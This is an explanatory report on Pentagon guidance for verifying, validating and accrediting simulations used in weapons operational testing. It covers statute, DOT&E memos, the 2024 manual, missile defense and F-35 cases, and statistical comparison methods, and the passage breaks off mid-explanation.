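# Pentagon guidance on validating models and simulations for operational test

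## The testing office, the law on simulation and the guidance since 1989

Operational testing is the field testing of a weapon or other military system by the kind of people who will use it, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees this testing for major programs. The Director and staff (DOT&E, or the testing office) use the results to judge whether a system works. Testers cannot stage some important conditions, such as a mass missile raid or an encounter with an enemy radar that the United States does not possess, so programs simulate them. In this report, simulation includes computer models, simulators with people at the controls, laboratory rigs and digital twins. Since 1989 the testing office has issued guidance on when to trust simulation results.

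Operational testing examines whether a system will be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. A weapon can meet every requirement in its contract and still fail its crew, so testers ask whether typical troops can accomplish their missions with it (effectiveness) and keep it working in the field (suitability). In live fire testing, which has a narrower purpose, testers fire real munitions at a system to learn how well it and its crew survive, and fire the system's own munitions at realistic targets to learn how lethal they are.

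Congress created the testing office in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace that vote to scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon canceled the gun soon after the new office judged it ineffective. The military services had been evaluating the weapons they bought, often after committing years of money and their reputations to them, and Congress wanted an evaluator with no stake in the results.

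The Director's powers come mainly from section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. No major program may begin operational testing until the Director has approved the test plan in writing. After testing, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress and the Secretary of Defense receive the same report. The Pentagon may not make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until Congress has the report. The section gives the Director no veto, so the Pentagon may then proceed even if the report is unfavorable.

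### The legal limit on simulation

Subsection (a) of section 4171 bars certain programs from going beyond low-rate production until they have completed initial operational testing. Under subsection (h), operational testing for this purpose does not include an assessment "based exclusively on" computer modeling, simulation, or analysis of design and program documents. People often summarize the law as a rule that simulation alone cannot be an adequate operational test, which is right in effect but broader than the wording.

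Because of the word "exclusively," a program that flew a handful of live missions and simulated several hundred would not violate the clause. The statute leaves the Director to judge whether a handful is adequate, and most of the guidance exists to constrain that judgment. The bar covers only major weapon programs, their designated major subprograms and, since a 2017 amendment, elements of the ballistic missile defense system, so a smaller program can fall outside it.

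The testing office had taken much the same position before Congress did. In January 1989, DOT&E's *Policy for the Application of Modeling and Simulation* (1989) cited the existing statutory definition of operational testing, which begins with "the field testing," and concluded that simulation could support an operational test but could not count as one. Congress enacted the explicit exclusion that November, and its wording was unchanged in the U.S. Code as of November 2026.

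The 1989 policy still gave simulation a role. It listed what keeps field tests from being complete: cost, safety, secrecy, treaties, too few test articles, too little room to maneuver, and the wrong terrain and weather. A field test reproduces only part of a war. The policy therefore let testers use simulation to extend field tests, and use field test results to judge whether the simulation was any good.

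### Verification, validation and accreditation

Three separate judgments stand between a finished simulation and its use as evidence. An invented case shows how they come apart.

Suppose a team builds a simulation of a ship's radar. The designers specify a single calculation, the strength of the echo from a target, which falls with the fourth power of distance. The radar detects whatever returns an echo above a fixed threshold, so the detection range R depends on the target's radar cross-section σ (how large it looks to a radar) as

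R = k · σ^(1/4)

where k bundles together the radar's power, antenna and sensitivity.

*Verification* is checking that the team built the simulation as its designers specified. For example, if the designers specified that doubling the distance should cut the echo's strength to a sixteenth, the simulation passes if its output shows that drop.

*Validation* is officially defined as finding out how accurately a simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model." To validate the simulation of the ship's radar, testers fly an aircraft with a radar cross-section of 10 square meters past the real ship at an altitude of 10,000 meters. The real and simulated radars both detect it at about 300 kilometers, and their results also agree for flights at other high altitudes. The simulation is therefore valid for estimating how far away the ship can detect high-flying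 aircraft.

Suppose the simulation is then used to estimate how much warning the crew will get of a sea-skimming missile with a cross-section of 0.1 square meters, a hundredth of the aircraft's. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so the simulation divides the aircraft's range by about 3.2 and gives 95 kilometers. But the antenna stands 20 meters above the water and the missile flies at 10, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 31 kilometers away. At 300 meters a second, the crew has less than two minutes of warning, against more than five in the simulation. The code correctly implements the design, but the designers never specified a horizon, and the high-altitude flights could not have exposed the omission.

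*Accreditation* is the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for one stated use. Here the responsible official should accredit the simulation for high-flying aircraft, but not for sea-skimming missiles until someone has added the horizon to the simulation and compared the new version with low-altitude flights. Whether a simulation "is validated" has no meaningful answer unless a use is stated. In DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016), the Director at the time called it "extremely dangerous" to carry results into a region where the physics differs, as from the aircraft to the missile.

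### Who does what

Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.102 (2024), titled *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, sets the current division of labor.

The program manager, who runs the purchase of the radar, provides the money and the schedule. The manager books the flights that yield live data, writes contracts that give the government access to the contractor's models, keeps the data for the life of the program and tracks every known limitation of the simulation. The manager also sets up a working group where the other parties coordinate.

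The simulation manager develops the simulation and controls its versions. The manager also plans the verification and validation and delivers the report on them.

The operational test agency, the military service's independent test organization, is responsible for accrediting the simulation. It writes down at the start how accurate the simulation must be, decides at the end whether the simulation has met that standard, and plans the "runs for record", whose results enter the official evaluation. The service's live fire organization does the same for live fire testing.

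For programs on its oversight list, the testing office approves the simulation strategy in the test master plan (the document that sets out a program's tests, simulations and resources) and reviews the validation plans. It does not accredit simulations, but only it can waive the rule that accreditation must come before the runs for record. After those runs, its staff independently analyze the validation evidence and the simulation results and decide how to use them in the Director's own evaluation. The office can decline to rely on a simulation even if an agency has accredited it.

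The arrangement's one weakness is that the 2024 manual makes a single manager responsible for both developing a simulation and validating it. The 1989 policy required the people who established confidence in a model to be independent of both its developers and its users. Independent review now comes later, from the test agency and the testing office, and it depends on their having people who can tell a thorough validation report from a thin one.

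### From the 1989 policy to the 2024 manual

Under the 1989 policy, a program that wanted to use simulation in an operational test had to put it in the test master plan in advance, or the Director would ordinarily refuse it. That rule still shapes practice. An appendix listed dozens of questions for reviewers to ask the modelers, including "Do we always win in this model application? If so, why?" Only one question was about statistical confidence, and the policy prescribed no method for comparing a simulation with live data. A memo titled "Modeling and Simulation" followed on June 4, 2002.

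In a memo of March 14, 2016, to the heads of five test organizations, the Director, J. Michael Gilmore, described the results of that latitude. The quality of validation varied greatly across the services and across systems, he wrote, and in several cases an agency had accredited a model after someone looked at live and simulated results side by side and found them "close enough," often "by some undefined measure of goodness." Nobody can check a judgment like that. On a chart that runs to 300 kilometers, two detection curves 10 kilometers apart look nearly identical, but whether 10 kilometers matters depends on the question. A viewer also can't tell from a glance how many flights produced the live curve, or how easily chance could have produced the match. Gilmore told the agencies to apply formal statistical tests wherever they could, and he clarified his instructions in a second memo on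 January 17, 2017.

The manual of December 9, 2024 absorbed and canceled the three memos of 2002, 2016 and 2017. It kept much of the substance of Gilmore's guidance, and the bigger change was in the guidance's authority. Gilmore had written to test commanders about what he expected to see, whereas the manual binds every part of the Defense Department, including the program managers who control the budgets for live data. On the same day, the Department of Defense issued a parent instruction, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), and companion manuals, including Manual 5000.101 on AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

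### The office since May 2025

Less than six months later, the office that had written the manual lost most of its staff. On May 27, 2025, in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He said the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

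The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Part of the cut has since been reversed. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, breaks the posts down by area. Its count starts lower, at 89 in May 2025, but also falls to 30 in June, then rises to 45 by January 2026.

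In its June 30, 2026 report, GAO credited the reorganization with streamlining some processes, but most of its findings were critical. The remaining action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. The halt to contractor support cut off access to test data for about two months. The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though staff attributed some of the removals to canceled or merged programs. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers feared that the services would use that pathway to avoid operational and live fire testing.

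The same officers warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Their office had just been cut, and GAO reported the warning as their view, without counting missed defects. It is easy to see how problems with a simulation could be missed, however, because reanalyzing a validation report takes a specialist in the system and some command of statistics, and a reviewer with too many programs will be tempted to accept the agency's conclusions without checking them. Warren and Norcross want the cuts reversed, and complain that the Pentagon has never produced the analysis behind them. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the office's budget request to be sufficient for its legal duties. As of June 2026 the office was still studying its workload.

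On July 30, 2026, the office took down the links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. The new Director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal on the ground that other countries could use AI to work out American vulnerabilities from them, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The office also pulled the reports after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Critics answer that the law requires an unclassified version of each annual report, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) cites a second statute under which the Pentagon must post such reports online. Aggregation is a real concern, since many harmless facts can add up to a harmful one. But POGO found the files still at their old addresses on August 17 and has published its own copies, so removing the links probably hindered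 American readers more than it hindered foreign intelligence services.

The rules are also due for revision. In March 2026, DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals," and repeated that simulations need rigorous and continuous validation. Part of the pressure comes from GAO, whose *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that Pentagon test policies lagged behind the practice of leading companies, notably in the use of digital twins. As of March 2026, all 13 of GAO's recommendations were still open, and the Pentagon planned to revise its department-wide test policies by the end of the year. In July 2026, the official list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications* (the department now calls itself the Department of War), still showed 5000.101 and 5000.102 with their original date of December 9, 2024 and no amendments.

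## What a program must show before its simulation counts as evidence

A program begins to justify its use of simulation in the test master plan, often years before the runs for record. Each plan contains a table called the integrated decision support key. Under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), this table lists the coming decisions on the program, such as whether to start full-rate production, and the live data and simulation results each decision requires. The program must therefore state how much of its evidence will come from simulation early enough that it can still book test ranges and negotiate contracts.

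### The five elements of the 2016 memo

In DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016), Gilmore listed the information about a simulation that master plans and test plans should include. The invented example of a ship radar whose designers left out the horizon shows the purpose of each item.

1. *The output to be compared.* The plan names the simulation output that the evaluation will use, and the measure that will match it against live data. For the radar, detection range is the obvious output. But the crew's survival depends on seconds of warning, so the plan should name that too.
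2. *The range of conditions.* The plan lists the conditions over which the testers will validate the simulation. If the radar's plan had listed target altitudes from 10 to 10,000 meters, a reviewer could have seen that every flight was near the top of the range.
3. *The plan for collecting live and simulated data.* The testers explain how they will vary the conditions. They also state whether the live data will cover the whole operational envelope and, if not, which part.
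4. *The statistical risk.* The testers estimate how likely they are to miss a real error in the simulation, or to see one that isn't there, and use those odds to decide how many flights they need.
5. *The validation method.* For each measure, the plan describes how the testers will show that simulated and live results agree. They may plot the two side by side, but they also need formal statistical tests where possible, including some measure of how big the differences are.

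Gilmore allowed programs to keep using expert review and comparison with other models, but he considered these methods inadequate on their own. A program that could not use statistical methods had to explain why and defend its alternative. He also cared more about the whole simulation than about its parts. The radar case supports this priority, because even if the models of the antenna, the receiver and the target each matched laboratory measurements perfectly, the assembled simulation would still detect targets through the Earth.

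### What the 2024 manual added

The Department of Defense manual keeps all five elements and requires more detail. The validation plan must now describe any condition the testers will not vary and any parameter missing from the simulation, if either could significantly change the results. The horizon is such a missing parameter, but the radar's designers could have declared it only if they had thought of it.

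The plan must also list the test points the team will run in the simulation, such as a target of 0.1 square meters approaching at an altitude of 10 meters in heavy rain. Because the team writes the list beforehand, a reviewer can tell whether it later dropped the points where the simulation did badly.

Another addition is a plan for version control. Evidence about a simulation applies only to the version that produced it, and programmers change simulations often. After someone adds a horizon to the radar simulation, the earlier comparisons describe code no longer in use. This includes the comparisons for high-flying aircraft, whose results the change shouldn't affect. The manual doesn't specify how large a change requires the team to validate again, so the agency and the testing office have to decide case by case.

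The manual also calls for repeated cycles of prediction, live test and refinement throughout the program's life. Modelers predict the result of a live event, testers run the event, and the modelers use any discrepancy to improve the simulation. The cycles start with components in a laboratory and work up to the complete system, so that modelers find errors while they are still easy to fix.

A companion rule forbids a team to validate a simulation with data that it used to create, fit or train it. The radar equation, in which detection range is k times the fourth root of the target's cross-section, shows why. Suppose the team doesn't know k and sets it from a single flight in which the real radar detects a target of 10 square meters at 300 kilometers:

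k = 300 / 10^(1/4) ≈ 169

If the team now simulates the same flight, the result is 300 kilometers, exactly matching the live result. The match is guaranteed because the team used that flight to set k, and it would be just as exact if detection range really varied with the square root of cross-section. Testing the simulation requires a flight that wasn't used to set k. For example, the simulation predicts a detection range of 169 kilometers for a target of 1 square meter, which a live flight could confirm or contradict.

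Once the modelers have used a flight to refine the simulation, they can't use it to validate the refined version. The flight was a fair test of the version that made the prediction, but the refinement has replaced that version. A program that keeps refining its simulation will therefore need new live data at the end, and the manual doesn't advise how to divide a small number of flights between refinement and validation. The need for new data may be the manual's hardest requirement for a program that can afford only a few flight tests a year.

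The last major addition concerns contracts, which should give the government the contractor's test data as well as its models, along with access to its experts and help refining the simulation as new data come in. The F-35 fighter shows what can happen without such terms. Its simulation depends on a component called "F-35 in a Box," which replicates the software of the aircraft's radar, electronic warfare system and other sensors. Disputes over intellectual property and software licenses helped delay the trials, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*.

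### How a simulation gets accredited

At the start, the operational test agency sets out its acceptance criteria in an accreditation plan, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. Those criteria then shape the collection of live data. For the radar, the agency might decide that the simulation's estimate of the crew's warning time can be off by no more than 10 seconds. If the agency set that limit only after seeing an error of 15 seconds, it might be more inclined to accept 15.

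Accreditation covers only the part of the operational envelope where the team has finished verification and validation. Even if another program has validated the simulation, the agency must check whether that work meets the manual's standards and applies to the new use.

For programs on the oversight list, the simulation manager must send the final validation plan to the testing office at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the runs for record. That is enough time to read the plan but seldom enough to fix it. If a reviewer notices that low-altitude flights are missing, for example, the program is unlikely to find a range and a target drone within a month. As worded, the deadline might even let a program submit its final plan 30 days before accreditation, after most of the live flights are over. The manual's instruction that managers share drafts "early and often" can help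 prevent such surprises only if the testing office has people free to read them.

The agency then holds a readiness review and delivers an accreditation report, which must explain how much the remaining uncertainty matters for the intended use. Accreditation must come before the runs for record, unless the testing office waives that rule, so that the results can't influence the decision. An agency that had already seen the results would know whether they favored the weapon, and a service that badly wanted the weapon would have a motive to accept a favorable simulation and find fault with an unfavorable one.

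DOT&E can also reject the plans on which accreditation depends. In fiscal 2025, it approved 87 test plans and 28 master plans or test strategies. It disapproved one test plan and one master plan, both because the programs had not set aside enough resources to verify, validate and accredit their simulations. It often attached conditions to its approvals, and these commonly concerned the plans for validating simulations.

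### When validation fails or the data are missing

Gilmore's memo left three courses open to a program whose simulation fails validation, or which lacks the data to attempt it.

- The program can stop using the simulation and consider whether it can correct the shortfalls.
- It can collect the missing data.
- It can use the simulation anyway, with a clear explanation of which areas lack sufficient validation, and consider more live testing.

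Under the last of these, the radar program could report the simulated warning times with a note that nobody has validated them for sea-skimming missiles.

That course is the cheapest and the easiest to abuse. The program has to consider more live testing but doesn't have to do any. The caveat can also get lost between a technical report and a briefing slide, where "five minutes of warning" may appear without it. But a flat ban on partly validated simulations would discard useful information, and sometimes the missing data can't be collected because the United States doesn't possess the target. Trustworthy substitutes are scarce. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that recent programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies for use in operational testing. The 2024 manual is somewhat stricter than the memo, warning that a lack of live data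 may prevent accreditation for the affected part of the envelope.

### Missile defense since 2010

American missile defense links radars, satellites, command centers and several kinds of interceptor. Flight tests are expensive, safety rules restrict them, and they cannot reproduce a large raid, so evaluating the whole system depends heavily on simulation. In fiscal 2010 the Missile Defense Agency, which develops much of the system, began a revised test program to collect the data needed to accredit its models. In its fiscal 2016 report, DOT&E wrote that the lack of accredited models still limited its quantitative evaluations, as it had found every year since fiscal 2010.

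In a December 2015 flight test in Hawaii, Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of a Navy missile defense system, launched an interceptor using data from a separate radar, then completed the engagement with data from its own. Ground tests and simulations had demonstrated every aspect of an engagement that relied on the separate radar. But the simulations were unaccredited and no flight test had done so, so DOT&E was less certain of the capability than the volume of results might suggest.

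DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2025 independent accreditations of the agency's models had sped up, but significant gaps remained. These included validating models of the debris left by an intercept, which can confuse sensors as they look for the next warhead, and accrediting a model of Patriot, the Army's air and missile defense system.

The largest missing piece is a simulation of the whole system. The Missile Defense Agency had been building a high-fidelity one that would follow an engagement from end to end, but it removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. The testing office had asked for one since fiscal 2014, and now says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without it.

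Flight test design adds to the funding problem. According to the same DOT&E report, the agency often designs tests to demonstrate a particular new capability, which makes them less realistic and less useful for validating models. Adversaries are also developing missiles faster than the agency can develop targets and threat models to represent them, so even a program that accredits more models each year can fall behind.

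In September 2025, however, the agency delivered results from two sets of simulation runs for record for Aegis Sea-Based Terminal, which defends against missiles in the last phase of their flight. The testing office had approved the plans for these runs. Flight tests and high-fidelity simulation together showed that the system can engage some hypersonic missiles, though its planned live intercept of a hypersonic target had not yet taken place.

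In DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*, the Director at the time praised a "fully accredited" set of digital tools that fed simulated targets into live Patriot batteries. The crews and their equipment faced missile, cyber and electronic attacks at once, a combination that would be very hard to stage. This praise is consistent with the later complaint about a missing Patriot model, because the tools simulated an attack on a real Patriot battery, while a test of the whole missile defense system may need to simulate Patriot itself.

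Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense connects radars and launchers, including Patriot's, through a common command network. Its follow-on operational test started late, in June 2025, because of problems with the simulations meant to supply realistic threats. The program tried to get the simulations accredited before the test began but could not fix every problem. As a result, DOT&E did not expect to judge whether the system was effective until at least early 2026, after a retest. The office had recommended a better set of simulations for the program in each of its three previous annual reports.

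### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 program had to show that the aircraft could survive and win against modern air defenses and fighters, but open-air test ranges don't have the most advanced of these threats. The Pentagon therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment, a network of simulators at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits, a model called F-35 in a Box reproduces the aircraft's systems, and other models simulate the enemy and the surroundings.

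The fighter's initial operational test began in 2018, and the test team finished the last open-air trial in June 2021. The team then waited more than two years for the simulation. In January 2023, the program hoped to complete the remaining trials by the end of August, but the testing office considered even that date at risk because validation could reveal more problems (Navy Times, *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision*, 2023). Technical trouble and the pandemic also contributed to the delays, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

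The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulation "with limitations" on September 1, 2023. Its developers still had 65 deficiencies to correct, some of them in F-35 in a Box, the simulated battlespace, and the models of friendly and enemy systems. The testing office assessed the measures meant to compensate for these problems, judged that the testing would be adequate, and approved the trials, as DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* recounts. The team completed all 64 by September 21:

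| Simulated mission | Trials for record |
|---|---|
| Defense against enemy aircraft | 11 |
| Defense against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defenses | 31 |
| Total | 64 |

Accreditation thus preceded the runs for record, as the 2024 manual would later require, but by less than three weeks. It came at the end of a long delay, when everyone involved had reason to want the trials finished. The known deficiencies make the decision an example of Gilmore's third course, in which a program uses an imperfect simulation and declares its limits. They don't prove that the results were wrong, since a flaw in the model may not have affected the missions flown.

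Douglas C. Schmidt, then the Director, told a House subcommittee in April 2024 that the initial operational test had been adequate to evaluate the F-35's overall mission capability. Schmidt (2024) said the evaluation drew on 89 open-air mission trials, 75 live weapon events and the 64 simulated trials. Simulation therefore supplied about two-fifths of the mission trials. The public version of the office's February 2024 report blacks out the overall conclusions about the aircraft, according to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on March 12, about a month after the report.

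The wait for the simulation delayed that decision but barely slowed production of the aircraft. Manufacturers had built more than 900 F-35s by the time the simulated trials ended, all of them officially in low-rate production. The rule can keep a program in that initial phase until its simulation is accredited, but if the Pentagon keeps buying in the meantime, the rule gives troops little protection from flaws that only the simulated trials could reveal.

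The 2023 accreditation also doesn't cover newer versions of the fighter. The next simulated F-35 trials will use a model of later aircraft software, which engineers began installing at Patuxent River in August 2024. As of March 2026, the program expected to deliver an initial version of the model after only limited checks, continue verification and validation through fiscal 2026, and obtain accreditation early in fiscal 2027. The program planned to fund only two more releases of F-35 in a Box after those trials under the initial contract for the current round of upgrades. DOT&E wants a new release of the model for every release of new aircraft capability, because otherwise pilots would be testing an aircraft that the simulation doesn't represent.

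Other programs are waiting to use the same facility. Trey Rawls, commander of the Air Force's operational test agency, AFOTEC, has promoted it as a place to test all future programs. The shared battlespace could save each program years of work, but each will need accreditation for its own intended use, supported by live data on its own aircraft.

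## Comparing simulated results with live results

Both the validation plan and the accreditation decision depend on how testers compare simulated results with live ones. Five months before Gilmore's 2016 memo, McGinnity and Freeman (2015) wrote in *Statistical Design and Validation of Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Tools* that the Pentagon had little or no guidance on the science of making such comparisons. Both worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, and its statisticians have since supplied many of the methods. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) relies heavily on the institute's *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis*, by Wojton, Avery and colleagues (2019). The guidebook is a collection of techniques, and programs don't have to follow it.

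### Choosing live trials and simulation runs

Live trials are scarce, so testers plan them as a designed experiment. They vary several conditions at once, in a pattern that lets them separate the effect of each. They also run the trials in random order, so that they don't mistake the effect of rising afternoon temperatures for an effect of the target.

The guidebook gives the example of a laser that turns heat-seeking missiles away from helicopters. Five conditions vary, including the target's range and the type of missile. Running every combination once would take 48 trials (the guidebook gives 162, which doesn't match the levels it lists). About 34 well-chosen trials give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of each condition and of each pair of conditions acting together, if those effects are twice as large as the random scatter between trials. In validation, an error smaller than the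 scatter can still matter, and detecting it takes more trials.

Simulation runs are usually cheap, and many simulations give the same output whenever the inputs are the same. Repeating a run of such a simulation adds no information, so testers use a space-filling design, which spreads the runs across the operational envelope. A common type is the Latin hypercube. To plan ten runs that vary two conditions, the tester draws a ten-by-ten grid and places one run in each row and each column. Ten runs along the diagonal would satisfy that rule but leave most of the grid empty, so software picks an arrangement that keeps the closest pair of runs as far apart as possible. A rule of thumb is ten runs per continuous condition for each combination of categories such as target type.

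Miller (2023), in *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*, illustrates the benefit of a space-filling design with simulated paper airplanes. The distance flown depends on the speed and angle of the throw, and a graph of it has ridges and several peaks. A typical live-test design, which assumes simple trends, would miss them. The space-filling design used 300 runs over three types of airplane, five times as many as the rule of thumb suggests.

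Simulators operated by people, such as the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, need a different approach. Two pilots can fly the same simulated mission and get different results, so the Department of Defense recommends repeated runs, as in a live test.

Some simulation runs must reproduce the conditions of the live trials, whatever the design. The Department of Defense manual requires live data that testers can compare directly with the runs for record.

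### Metamodels and the 2017 memo

A metamodel is a simple statistical summary of a simulation. Analysts fit it to the simulation's outputs, then use it to predict what the simulation would produce under conditions they haven't run. The simulation may contain millions of lines of code, but the metamodel might be short enough, as Miller puts it, to fit in an email. Haman and Miller (2022), in *Metamodeling Techniques for Verification and Validation of Modeling and Simulation Data*, recommended the technique to the people who validate simulations for the testing office.

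For a simulation with no randomness and a numerical output, the usual choice is a Gaussian process. It reproduces every simulated result exactly and assumes that similar conditions give similar results. A common formula for how strongly the results at two points are related is

K(r) = τ² · exp(−r²/λ)

where r is the distance between the points, τ² reflects how much the output varies overall, and λ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Predictions therefore become less certain farther from the nearest run.

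If the simulation includes randomness, analysts can use a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each condition. For the paper airplanes, the predicted distance is an average for the type of airplane (9.3 meters for the dart) plus an adjustment for speed and another for angle. Experts can check whether each curve makes sense. In both cases, analysts hold back some simulation runs to check that the metamodel predicts results it was not fitted to.

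A metamodel can reveal errors in a simulation without a live trial. If a simulation of a ship's radar left out the horizon, a graph of the metamodel's predicted detection range against target altitude would be flat down to sea level, and a radar engineer would notice that the horizon was missing. But the metamodel describes only the simulation, so testers still need live data to check whether the simulation agrees with live results.

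Metamodels also help testers choose which conditions to test live. Simulations that predict poorly can help with this too, according to *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (McGinnity, 2016). The Navy's Weapons Analysis Facility connects real torpedo guidance hardware to a simulated ocean. Its computers couldn't reproduce full ocean conditions, so its predictions had limited accuracy. Testers could still use it to find which of dozens of factors mattered most, then plan costly shots at sea around those.

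Gilmore's 2016 memo concentrated on comparing simulated results with live data. His second memo, of January 17, 2017, made explicit that a program should also assess the simulation's output across the entire domain for which it seeks accreditation. The plan must therefore cover two sets of points, one for direct comparison with live trials and one for examining the whole domain. Testers should use metamodels to understand the results between and beyond the live trials, and to help estimate uncertainty there. *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, a DOT&E guidebook section that restates both memos, includes the clarification about the whole domain. DOT&E (2017) issued the updated guidebook two days after the second memo.

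*Advance M&S in Acquisition T&E* (Cortes, Wong and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the second memo as a re-emphasis of the first. That understates the change, because a program could have compared every live trial with the simulation without examining how the simulation behaved under conditions that had no live trials.

### An illustrative comparison

In a hypothetical example, a ship's infrared sensor detects aircraft at an average of 40 kilometers in 12 live trials and 43 kilometers in 400 simulated runs under the same conditions. Both sets of results have a standard deviation of 6 kilometers. The operational test agency decided beforehand to tolerate a bias of up to 4 kilometers in the simulation's average.

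The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

6 × √(1/12 + 1/400) ≈ 1.76 km

The observed difference of 3 kilometers is about 1.7 standard errors. If the simulation had no bias, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time (a p-value of about 0.09), so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A program might report this as a pass. But the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 kilometers, so the data are compatible with a perfect simulation and also with one whose error is well over the limit. The agency has not shown that the simulation meets its tolerance. (These figures assume that live and simulated results vary equally. The guidebook's version of the test drops that assumption and gives a p-value of about 0.11 and an interval from −0.8 to 6.8, which leads to the same conclusion.)

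The problem is that the test assumes the simulation is right until the data show otherwise, which McGinnity calls "backwards from what we normally do." With 12 live trials, the test has about a 62% chance (its power) of detecting a real bias of 4 kilometers. Raising the power to 80% would take about 19 live trials. More simulation runs would barely help, since even an unlimited number would lower the standard error from 1.76 to 1.73 kilometers.

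An equivalence test reverses the burden. It assumes that the bias is at least 4 kilometers until the data show that it is smaller. In the standard version, the simulation passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −4 and 4. Here that interval runs from about 0.1 to 5.9, so the simulation fails. The two tests reward very different behavior:

| Live trials | Chance that the ordinary test detects a 4 km bias | Chance that an unbiased simulation passes the equivalence test |
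|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | practically zero |
| 12 | 62% | 47% |
| 19 | 81% | 77% |
| 40 | 98% | 98% |

A program with a poor simulation is more likely to pass the ordinary test if it flies fewer live trials. The equivalence test instead gives a program with a good simulation a reason to fly more, though it may need many. If the true bias were 2 kilometers, which is within the tolerance, the program would need about 65 live trials for an 80% chance of passing.

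Large samples can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a difference too small to matter statistically significant. With 400 live trials and a difference of only 1 kilometer, the p-value would be about 0.02, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.8 kilometers, comfortably within the tolerance. The Department of Defense guidebook separates statistical significance from practical significance and accepts that a simulation can be valid despite a statistically significant difference. A reviewer learns most from comparing the interval with the tolerance.

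The guidebook also gives an example in which passing a statistical test is little evidence that a simulation matches the real system. The simulation succeeds in 8 of 22 runs and the real system in 1 of 4 trials. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples of successes and failures, gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of disagreement. But one success in four trials is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

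### Errors that cancel in an average

Suppose the sensor simulation overestimates detection range by 5 kilometers in daylight and underestimates it by 5 kilometers at night. If half the trials take place at night, the average bias is zero, and the overall comparison would hide errors that exceed the tolerance in both conditions.

McGinnity gives an even simpler example, in which four paired trials produce the same four numbers live and in simulation, but in different orders. The differences are 6, −3, −6 and 3, so they average zero even though no pair matches. The testing office lists averaging across conditions as a common pitfall of validation.

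Analysts can avoid it by putting the live and simulated results into one regression:

range = β₀ + β₁S + β₂N + β₃(S × N) + random error

Here S is 1 for a simulated result and 0 for a live one, and N is 1 at night and 0 by day. β₁ is the simulation's bias by day, 5 kilometers. β₃ is the change in that bias at night, −10 kilometers, so the night bias is −5 kilometers. With six live trials by day, six by night and 200 simulated runs in each condition, the analysis would detect the change about 81% of the time. The totals are still 12 live trials and 400 simulated runs, but the analysis is possible only if the testers flew some of the trials at night and recorded which ones.

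This kind of regression still describes average behavior in each condition, so it would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand missions. Such rare failures are a particular concern with AI-enabled systems.

### When live trials are too few

Many programs can't run 19 live trials, let alone 65. Torpedo shots are expensive, and testers can't fire real missiles at an aircraft with a crew aboard. Cortes and colleagues studied a program whose key measure required so many ships and combat systems that live firing alone was unaffordable. The final test design was adequate in itself but offered few chances to match simulated results with live ones. They also found that it was not widely known which statistical methods to use. Rigorous statistical validation is still hard to carry out, according to *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models*,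 from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

Testers can get more from the trials they have. A missile's miss distance carries more information than a record of hit or miss. Fisher's combined probability test can handle a single live shot in each condition. Analysts run the simulation many times for each shot and find how far out the live result lies in the cloud of simulated ones. They express that as a p-value, then combine the p-values:

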